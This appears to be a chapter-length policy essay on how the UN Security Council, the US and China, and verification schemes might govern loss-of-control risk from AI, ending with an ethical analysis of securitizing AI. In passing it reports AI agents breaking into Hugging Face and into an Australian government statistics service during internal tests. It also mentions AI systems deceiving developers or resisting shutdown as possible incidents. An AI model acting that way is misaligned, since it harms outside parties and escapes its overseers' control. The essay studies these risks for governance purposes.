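Ten weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the heads of the two companies, Sam Altman and Clem Delangue, both addressed the UN Security Council. France, which held the Council's rotating presidency, called the meeting for September 23, 2026, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The other two briefers were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio. Reuters had reported beforehand that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, would also speak (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*), but Xinhua's account of the meeting names only the other four. If that account is complete, the Council heard from three American companies and no Chinese one, which made it easier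 for Beijing to regard the danger as an American problem.

The Council had met formally on AI three times before. Britain chaired the first meeting, in July 2023, where China said that the technology should not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people (ThePrint, *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*). The United States called the second meeting, in December 2024, and South Korea the third, in September 2025. The third covered military uses, peacekeeping and the gap between rich and poor countries (Security Council Report, *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The 2026 meeting was the first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

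Bengio spoke at the last two meetings, and his warnings became more urgent. In 2025 he asked governments to plan for scenarios in which nobody could bring AI back under control, "even if their probability is small", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). A year later he began by describing what AI agents had done over the summer and called the dangers "real and imminent".

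### What the four briefers asked for

Amodei and Altman both described a threat to everyone. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). But most of the measures the four briefers asked for were modest.

Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a way for states to verify each other's commitments. Altman asked for shared standards for measuring what models can do, and for secure channels for governments and the operators of power grids and similar systems to warn each other of new weaknesses. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they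 can keep them safe. Xinhua reports this as a principle for companies, though it would be a demanding rule if a government enforced it.

*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* calls on governments to make developers show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as safe to release. The training requirement matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which a rule about releases would not have covered. Bengio also calls for licenses, as in medicine and aviation, and compulsory liability insurance. He disagrees with companies that say competition forces them to hurry, and says they can slow down.

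Delangue worried mainly about unequal access to AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and everyone else. He wanted developers to publish full records of what their agents do, and he favored wider use of open-source tools. He also warned against letting science-fiction imagery drive decisions. His company hosts open-source models, so wider use of open-source tools would suit its business, but it was also the victim of the July break-in.

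All four wanted better reporting of AI incidents. This measure also required the least of governments, because a developer can report an accident and continue the project. The United States and China were already discussing their own notification channel before their leaders met that week.

### How the permanent members answered

Britain gave the companies' warnings the strongest support. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said the executives were telling governments that the companies could not be left to prevent disaster "from befalling the world", and added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." His statement is close to acknowledgement in words, and is clearer than anything Britain persuaded other governments to sign at Bletchley.

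Barrot compared AI to atomic energy in the 1940s and said that governments had to regulate it to avoid the worst. He argued that developers should not increase AI's capabilities faster than people learn to understand and control the risks, and he urged states to write common rules within the UN, according to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), another Xinhua report. France also had to justify bringing the subject to the Council, and it argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous knowledge of cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That argument concerns misuse, which is a more familiar danger to diplomats than loss of control.

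Speaking for the United States, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create a new structure of global governance. He instead offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. The United States had taken a different line at the Council's December 2024 meeting. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it, and a British diplomat praised American leadership on AI governance, including the first General Assembly resolution on AI (Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). In September 2025, Kratsios rejected UN control of American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. The American position therefore changed with the administration, and it did not change back after the July break-in.

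China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI the common wealth of humanity, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing it, and asked for a stronger voice for developing countries, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He supported better regulation and cross-border emergency response for the risks that AI itself creates, and said humans must keep the final decision over its military uses. He also attacked exclusive technology clubs, clearly referring to American restrictions. But Xinhua's report mentions no specific limit that China would accept on its own developers. Fu welcomed the kind of global structure that Kratsios refused, but didn't say what it would forbid, so the two were closer on commitment to measures, the second level of acceptance, than they sounded.

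Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, objected to holding the discussion in the Council. He said Western states dominated it and would use it to protect their lead in AI, while Africa, Asia and Latin America had too few seats, according to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). He preferred specialized UN bodies, one for cyberattacks and another for autonomous weapons. He accepted that human control was the main way to reduce the risks, but said each state decides for itself what form that control takes.

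Repkin's complaint about the seats was reasonable, but Liberia's ambassador, who might have been expected to share it, said that technology affecting war and sovereignty was "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Neither of Repkin's alternatives, a forum on cyberattacks and one on autonomous weapons, is responsible for dealing with a civilian AI system that its developer can no longer control.

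### Guterres and Trump

Days before the Assembly opened, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Including inequality probably appealed to poorer countries but made the term less precise, since inequality does not threaten human survival as the other two might. On September 22, in his last address to the gathered leaders, he called for "responsible pacing" of AI development.

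Donald Trump spoke to the Assembly the same day. Borenstein and Peltz report that he praised AI as "superintelligence" and said the United States would reject efforts to control it while trying to win the race against China. This was a plain case of national securitization. Guterres could call for restraint on behalf of humanity, but governments, including Trump's, would have to practice it.

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. On September 21, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

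The Council does not appear to have followed its meeting with a resolution or a presidential statement, a weaker text that needs the consent of all fifteen members. The reports by Reuters, Xinhua, and Borenstein and Peltz mention neither. On November 24, Guterres returned to the Council and asked states to agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that Fu warned at the same debate against "overstretching the concept of national security". He was presumably referring to chip controls, but a government could use the same phrase to resist treating AI as a security matter at all.

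### What the Council could do

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council can determine that something is a threat to the peace. It can then use its powers under Chapter VII, which range from sanctions to military force, and make decisions that bind every UN member. The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace. In practice, the Council can call something a threat if at least nine of its fifteen members vote to do so and none of the five permanent members votes against it. This is probably the closest equivalent to securitization in international law, because the declaration itself allows the Council to use exceptional powers.

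The threat need not be military. In 2014 the Council unanimously called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, though it did not use Chapter VII.

The Council has twice used these powers almost as a world legislature. Less than three weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it passed Resolution 1373, which required all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. In 2004 it passed Resolution 1540, which required all states to adopt and enforce laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors (people and groups acting without a government's authority). Both votes were unanimous, although some governments complained that fifteen countries were making law for everyone.

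A similar resolution could address part of the AI problem. The Council could require every state to stop private groups from using AI to make biological weapons, which is close to Amodei's first proposal. Resolution 1540 already bars such groups from making those weapons by any means, so the new text would mainly add duties for AI developers. In principle, the Council could go further and require states to license their most advanced AI companies, since companies are also private bodies.

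That would be much harder politically. The permanent members accepted resolutions 1373 and 1540 because those texts targeted terrorists and smugglers and did not restrict the members' own arsenals. A rule on loss of control would apply first to the leading American and Chinese companies, and perhaps to their governments' own projects. Resolution 1540 also shows how slowly such duties take effect. It created a committee to monitor what states do, but no inspectors. Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026) reports that the committee was still briefing the Council in March 2026.

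The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* finds that governments have hardly worked out how Article 39 would apply to AI, and that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new Council body for it. The paper recommends regular briefings and better use of existing experts. It also argues that by repeating phrases such as "meaningful human control", states can gradually create customary law, which binds them without a treaty. That seems optimistic for loss of control of AI, because custom depends on what states do in the belief that the law requires it, and in September the United States and Russia both defended their right to decide for themselves.

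The Security Council can struggle to agree even on a text about terrorists' use of technology. On September 11, 2026, it was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense negotiations over references to specific groups and new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

### The climate vote of 2021

The Council has already been asked to treat another global danger, climate change, as a security matter. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a draft resolution that described the effects of climate change as a risk to peace and security. It asked the Secretary-General to make climate risks a central part of the UN's conflict prevention work and to report on them within two years. The draft did not invoke Chapter VII or require anyone to cut emissions. It had the support of 113 countries.

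Twelve of the fifteen members voted for the draft, including the United States, Britain and France. Russia and India voted against it and China abstained. The draft failed because Russia has a veto. Russia's ambassador said the text would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one, distract the Council from the real causes of conflicts, and give it an excuse to interfere almost anywhere. India's ambassador objected to an attempt to "securitize climate action" and thought the issue belonged in the UN climate talks, where every country has a say. China said climate change was fundamentally a development issue.

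Repkin's 2026 speech repeated much of this case, objecting that the Council was the wrong forum, that the agenda was Western, and that other states had too little say. The climate vote therefore suggests that Russia might block even a request for a report on AI. The prospects also look worse in one respect, because the United States supported the climate draft but opposes global governance of AI. But the objectors in 2021 could point to a climate treaty with nearly universal membership, and AI has no such treaty. A veto is also slightly more awkward now, because since 2022 a standing rule has required the General Assembly to meet and debate each one.

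An AI draft could avoid a veto, because a permanent member that dislikes a text can abstain, as China did in the climate vote. China or the United States might abstain on a resolution about terrorists and biological weapons, since neither would have to restrain its own military.

### Shared facts and a forum

States already have some institutions for agreeing on facts. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose terms the General Assembly set in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in their personal capacity and report every year, according to Security Council Report. The panel can also react quickly. In the week of the Council meeting, it published a brief on the July break-in and warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". But it cannot compel companies or governments to hand over information, so it relies mainly on what others disclose.

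The Panel presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution set up and which alternates between Geneva and New York. Every country can speak at the Dialogue, which answers part of Russia's complaint, but it cannot bind anyone. China has also promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, which Fu described to the Council as the first intergovernmental organization for AI. With several forums available, governments can respond to a difficult question in one by referring it to another.

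The G20, a group of large economies that includes all five permanent members, may be more useful. Britain takes over its presidency in 2027, and Miliband promised to make the control of AI central to its discussions and to seek a single set of global standards. The group cannot make law and works by consensus, so the United States could block a declaration there too. But in 2009, during the financial crisis, its leaders met in London and set up the Financial Stability Board, which helps set standards that national regulators apply. A board for AI testing could work the same way, though in 2009 the crisis had already hurt every member and the United States wanted the new body.

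### Inspection and enforcement

No international body can inspect an AI developer. People most often propose the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence that could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Guterres supported a new UN body that year and named the IAEA as one possible model, but his own advisory group on AI decided in 2024 not to recommend an agency for the time being. In November 2026 Guterres asked for "credible and independent oversight", which could mean an agency or something much weaker.

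The IAEA is best known for its inspections under the non-proliferation treaty. States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check that nobody has diverted it to a bomb. The five countries that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, which are also the Council's five permanent members, let inspectors into only the civilian plants they choose. An AI agency modeled on this system would inspect everyone except the countries with the most dangerous projects. To reduce the risk of losing control of AI, it would have to begin with the United States and China, which would require a power over them that the IAEA never had.

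Inspectors would also need something they could check. Bengio told the Council in 2025 that engineers were working on hardware and software to verify AI agreements between countries that do not trust each other. If that work succeeds, inspectors might not need to see a company's secrets, which would remove one of the better reasons to refuse inspections.

The IAEA also depends on others for enforcement. Its board found that Iran had broken its obligations and reported the case to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions in December 2006. Unlike Iran, the United States and China can veto Council resolutions, so an AI agency that caught either of them cheating could publish the finding but could not expect the Council to act on it.

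Countries could enforce some rules without the Council. After the September meeting, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called on every country to shut AI companies out of its market if they could not meet basic safety requirements. The European Union's market is large enough for such a threat to matter to AI companies, but carrying it out would cut EU businesses off from the best models. Market bans would not affect systems that governments build for their own use.

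## The US–China summits of 2026 and the AI incident channel

If the Security Council can't bind the United States and China, the two governments will have to accept limits voluntarily. They first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. White House and State Department officials represented the United States, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round while Joe Biden was president.

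In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give up much, since neither seems to have planned to hand that decision to a machine.

### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Donald Trump took up the subject again when he visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the dialogue would be useful because talks about safety would show Washington how far China had got and where it was vulnerable. A government can accept that argument without any concern for humanity, and Beijing can presumably make the same calculation.

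The first session took place in New York in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, CCTV News (2026) reported. It was part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva talks, but trade negotiators were now in charge. This may be only because they probably had the best working relationship. Even so, a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the talks on AI accidents, and either side could try to link concessions on AI safety to concessions on chips.

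After the summit, each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which gives the Chinese version, lists AI seventh of eight items, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. It describes an "AI Dialogue", with an exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

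The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump prefers it because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese text does not use the new term. No accident so far has involved superintelligence as researchers define it, so on a narrow reading none would count as an "SI incident". Nobody seems to intend that reading, but a government could use it to avoid reporting an incident.

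Neither text mentions a threat to humanity or sets a limit on what anyone may build. Xi went further in his remarks at the White House on September 24, saying the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Trump had emphasized competition, telling reporters earlier that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

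Before the summit, both governments had also dismissed warnings of extinction as a trick to help the other. Trump called them a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage. The Chinese leadership and state-backed media accused Dario Amodei of "fearmongering" to give the United States the advantage, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The episode suggests that a government already thinking about a rival can easily treat a warning about humanity as part of that rivalry.

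### What happened in November

Around November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that the two countries had started on a new round of the dialogue to protect both sides from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings (Sputnik's Chinese service, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a date. On November 24, after the Shenzhen summit, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin (2026), still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month.

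There is no public sign that the negotiators held a separate session. Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In September the Korea Times had taken "the next exchange" to mean that meeting, and the two governments may count it as the promised dialogue. If they do, the dialogue was short, because the whole meeting lasted an hour and Trump also wanted to talk about farm exports, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

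After the summit, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed guardrails for AI were good, but he did not say which guardrails. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it requires human involvement rather than control. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets after a ten-second look is involved in the decision, but few people would call that control. Until the governments publish a text, the reported agreement on military AI also rests on Bessent's account alone.

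On the same day, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's two positions are compatible, because a president can support guardrails while refusing to let others design them. They leave a bilateral deal possible, but one with an international inspectorate is very unlikely.

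Ng expects the leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They would have an obvious opportunity there to set a date for the AI talks or name the people who will run the channel. But the trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, and will probably take up most of their attention.

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a three-way summit, where the three issued a "peace declaration". They reaffirmed Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that nobody can win a nuclear war, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. The declaration also covers UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials in international courts. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply. The declaration apparently does not cover AI, since The Korea Times' detailed account, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026),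 mentions AI only as a topic Trump and Xi discussed separately.

The three leaders could easily have added a sentence saying that no country can win by losing control of AI. They apparently didn't, which is some evidence that they do not yet see that danger as similar to nuclear war. But such a sentence might have changed little. All five recognized nuclear powers signed the equivalent sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, and seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use.

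### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company's AI agents get into a Chinese hospital network during a test. Somebody at the company has to notice, work out that its agents are responsible, and tell the US government. An official then has to decide the incident is serious enough to report and send a message to a named counterpart in Beijing. The counterpart has to believe the message, warn the hospital, and keep the rest of the Chinese government from treating the intrusion as an attack.

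The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how long the early steps can take. A hotline would have been no use for about a week, because nobody yet knew there was anything to report. American law may not help much. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gave large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatened imminent death or serious injury. For a crisis channel to work, each country would have to require its own companies to report faster.

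The two governments haven't said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed this out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* on the day the White House released its text, and it was still true in mid-November. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. If the service had been Chinese, it is unclear whether Washington would have had to use the channel. If such cases count, the channel might carry a message every few weeks, and officials could stop reading them closely. If only deaths or damaged power grids count, the governments wouldn't have to report the incidents that give the best warning of worse ones.

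The governments also haven't said who would staff the AI channel. Handling an alert requires people who can understand a technical report and reach a minister at any hour. China's record with crisis lines is discouraging. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defense minister and Beijing declined. The September summit included a promise to finish a memorandum on military crisis communication, which might help if the military line and the AI channel share staff.

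The largest gap is in how governments would respond to an alert. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that without a common understanding of how to respond, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A message saying that the incident was a technical failure may not prevent this, because an attacker would have good reason to send the same message.

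As an example with invented numbers, suppose Beijing thinks that half of all serious intrusions by American AI agents are deliberate. It expects Washington to report 90 percent of accidents and to disguise 30 percent of deliberate attacks as accidents. If Washington then reports an accident, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls from 50 percent to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25 percent, so the message is useful. But if Beijing expects Washington to disguise 90 percent of its attacks, the chance stays at 50 percent and Beijing learns nothing from the message.

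To be believed, the sender would have to add evidence that is hard to fake, such as logs of what the agents did or a chance to question the engineers. But telling Beijing how an agent got into a hospital would also reveal the flaw it used and what the model can do. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that isn't sensitive. This seems reasonable, though the details that would convince the other government may be the sensitive ones.

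### The hotline and the accident convention

News reports have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a telegraph line with operators on duty day and night. The two governments agreed to install it in June 1963, after the Americans had needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. They preferred writing to speech because people misunderstand each other more easily when they talk through interpreters in a hurry.

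The line was useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*, American aircraft took off toward it from a carrier in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were only going to investigate. The hotline didn't need a formal threshold for use, and had none, because Johnson knew what his aircraft were doing and could see how it might look from Moscow. A president may not know what AI agents are doing or how their actions might look to another government.

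A less famous agreement is closer to what the AI channel needs. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war, and to act in ways that reduced the chance of being misread. "Unauthorized" and "unexplained" also describe AI accidents rather well, and the agreement shows that two hostile governments can agree on what must be reported and on some duties that follow.

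The 1986 convention on notifying nuclear accidents, adopted after Chernobyl, applies when radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety. The country responsible must report the time, place, probable cause and likely spread. Every member must name a contact point that is always available. The state that had the accident still judges whether it matters for another state's safety, but since 1990 the IAEA has had a seven-level scale for rating an event's severity. A similar scale for AI could begin with agents that leave their test environment and end with systems that resist being shut down.

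AI incidents are easier to hide than nuclear accidents. Two days after the Chernobyl accident, workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout, and Moscow then admitted what had happened. Because other countries can detect radiation, a secretive government may as well report an accident early. An AI system that deceives its developers inside a Chinese or American laboratory produces nothing that the other country can detect. Even if AI agents break into computers abroad, the victim may notice the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. With less fear of exposure, a government would stay silent about the incidents that most embarrassed it.

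### What a binding agreement would need

Abiri calls the channel a good first step but points out that it works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss next what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent has put pre-release checks on the American agenda for the talks, according to EconoTimes, though the Chinese summary doesn't list them. If both governments agreed to require such checks, each would be accepting a limit on its own companies.

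The limit would have to be precise enough for two suspicious governments to agree on when someone had crossed it, and "human control" is too vague for that. Most proposals limit the computation used to train a model, because it can be counted. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require governments to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which date from 2022.

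In practice an H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A cluster of 16 would take about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, so it hardly matters if a few small clusters go unregistered. But 1,000 chips would get there in a month. They would draw about 1.4 megawatts, no more than a large office building, and a satellite could easily miss them. Reaching a looser limit of 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order, in a month would take 100,000 of these chips and about 140 megawatts, which is very hard to hide. A stricter limit is therefore harder for each country to check from outside, so it has to rely more on registers and inspectors.

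Any such limit also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into more efficient methods for this reason, but that research would be much harder to police than chips, and restricting it would probably offend many more people. A limit on training would also not have prevented the July break-in, which happened while the agents were running tests. An agreement on loss of control would need rules for how developers run powerful agents as well as how they train them.

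Research from 2025 gives cautious grounds for hope that compliance with AI agreements could be checked. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Ben Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions about how hard states would try to cheat, but still concluded that many agreements could be verified without speculative advances in technology. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent verification methods, all of which a state would have to defeat to cheat undetected. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. But Baker and colleagues warn that much of the technology has yet to be built, or tested against a determined opponent.

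Governments could use the cruder methods now. They can find large data centers from satellite images and power consumption, compare the chips a country declares with what the few manufacturers have sold, put inspectors and cameras inside declared sites, and interview the staff. The inspectors who enforced the 1987 missile treaty could count missiles, but an inspector in a data center can't tell by looking whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. To find out, the inspector needs either access to the work itself, which would expose the company's most valuable secrets, or a device that can check the work without revealing it. Such a device still needs development. The inspecting country must be convinced that nobody has tampered with it, and the host country must be convinced that it isn't being used for spying.

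Those suspicions have already come up over a much simpler proposal by American lawmakers, that exported chips should report their location. After they proposed it, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors. Nvidia denied that they did. That December the company said it had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The technique could serve a treaty quite well, but Beijing first encountered the idea as part of American export controls and may continue to see it that way. Chips designed and made in China would likewise need a version that Washington could trust.

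The verification methods that are ready now are mostly intrusive. Waiting for discreet ones would give the two governments an easier treaty to sign, but AI is improving quickly. They could begin with a joint program to build verification devices and try to defeat them, much as American and Soviet seismologists worked together on monitoring nuclear tests before their governments had agreed on much. The program wouldn't commit either side to a limit, and it would remove one of the more credible excuses for not agreeing to one.

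### First step or substitute

On the scale used for the other cases, the 2026 summits do not reach the first level. Xi's words about human control come close to acknowledgement, as his earlier ones did, but neither he nor Trump has said that AI threatens humanity, and Trump has ridiculed the idea. The channel isn't a commitment to measures either, because it leaves each government free to build what it likes. A binding duty to report serious accidents to a rival would be a small commitment, since states are ordinarily very reluctant to do that. In the September texts, the two governments agree to set up a channel but state no duty to use it. Nobody outside the two governments can judge compliance until an incident occurs that one of them should have reported.

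An incident channel could plausibly lead to wider cooperation. The ban on nuclear tests above ground came six weeks after the hotline agreement, and the first treaty limiting nuclear missiles came eight months after the accident agreement of 1971. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the working-level contacts agreed in Washington as an effort to make stability last beyond the leaders' personal relationship, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A channel could also give each side evidence about what the other believes, which rivals in a race lack. If Beijing learned that Washington reported embarrassing accidents honestly, it would have some reason to think Washington took the danger seriously.

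The nuclear sequence is weaker evidence than it looks. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958 and on missile limits since 1969, so the hotline and the accident agreement accompanied larger negotiations already under way. There are no such negotiations on AI now. The 1986 convention, which did not lead to any reactor closures, may be the better guide.

A channel can even make it easier to do nothing more, because officials who are asked what they are doing about loss of control can now point to it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said how much AI matters for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Notification suits governments in that position because it makes the race a little safer without slowing it. Such talks are also easy to stop. China suspended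 climate and military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island.

For now the second reading fits the record better, mostly because so little is known to have come of the promised November session. Fairly small measures could change that. If the two governments published a threshold, named the people on duty and put pre-release checks on a shared agenda, the channel would begin to look like the start of wider cooperation. The strongest evidence would be one government telling the other about an accident it could have kept secret.

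## Whether a claim to protect humanity from AI would be legitimate

Hardly anyone has objected to the incident channel on moral grounds, because it requires so little of Washington and Beijing. Limits on training, enforced by inspectors, would cost companies money, delay useful products and give some officials a great deal of power. Readers might therefore want to know whether such limits would be legitimate before supporting them.

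A claim that AI threatens humanity can be legitimate in the sense that its audience accepts it, or in the sense that it is morally justified. A claim can easily be one without the other. In 2003 the British Parliament accepted the case for invading Iraq, which rested largely on weapons that turned out not to exist. In 1944 Niels Bohr correctly predicted that secrecy about the atomic bomb would lead to an arms race, but he persuaded neither Churchill nor Roosevelt.

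Securitization theory mostly concerns the first sense. For the second, Rita Floyd of the University of Birmingham has developed just securitization theory, which borrows its structure from the just war tradition. That tradition asks when people may start a war, how they may fight it and what they owe each other afterward. In *Symposium introduction*, a short summary of her 2019 book, Floyd asks the same three questions about emergency measures, meaning conduct that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable because of the harm it risks. She requires neither the audience's consent nor that the securitizing actor be a legitimate authority. Under her theory, a small nonprofit's lack of authority therefore doesn't make its claim unjust, nor does unanimous support in the Security Council make a claim just.

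### Floyd's criteria applied to AI

Floyd sets five conditions for starting securitization. The first, **just reason**, is that a real existential threat exists, though it doesn't have to be lethal. In Floyd's *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* (2024), a democracy faces an existential threat if people at home are trying to turn it into a dictatorship, and human beings face one if they could no longer live as humans should. A permanent loss of control over AI would therefore count even if nobody died. The hardest question in the test is whether the threat is real, which the next part discusses.

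The **just referent** condition requires that the threatened thing deserve protection. Human beings qualify in their own right, so humanity does too. States, species and ecosystems qualify only if they serve human needs. A footnote in Floyd, Loader and colleagues (2022), *The morality of security*, limits the qualifying states to democracies, on the grounds that only democracies protect autonomy. The Chinese state would therefore not qualify, although the people living in it would. If Floyd is right, the United States and China could not justly securitize AI together on behalf of their two states, but they could do so on behalf of humanity.

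The **right intention** condition requires actors to sincerely intend to protect what they say they are protecting. An American pause designed to preserve an American lead would fail this condition, even if it made everyone safer. The sincerity of company heads who warn about their own products is also in doubt. But requiring pure motives would be unreasonable, since no government in the historical cases had them.

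**Proportionality** requires the expected good to exceed the expected harm, and only protection from the named threat counts as good. A government could not count benefits to its chip industry, but it would have to count the harm from delayed medicines. When the threat is extinction, this condition restrains very little. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths, which by this condition alone could justify harsh measures against a danger that almost certainly doesn't exist. Floyd's first condition, which requires a "sufficiently high probability", has to rule out such cases.

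The fifth condition is a reasonable **chance of success**, which Floyd measures against less harmful alternatives. The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale read it as ruling out resistance by the weak against the strong, but Floyd replied that the chance only has to be better than those alternatives offer. A treaty with one chance in five of working would meet the condition if ordinary regulation had one in ten. But a failed attempt can also leave people worse off than no attempt. If the US government took over its AI companies in the name of humanity and Beijing responded by racing, the takeover would have increased the danger it was meant to reduce. Aschenbrenner and Futerman disagree about whether a takeover would have this effect.

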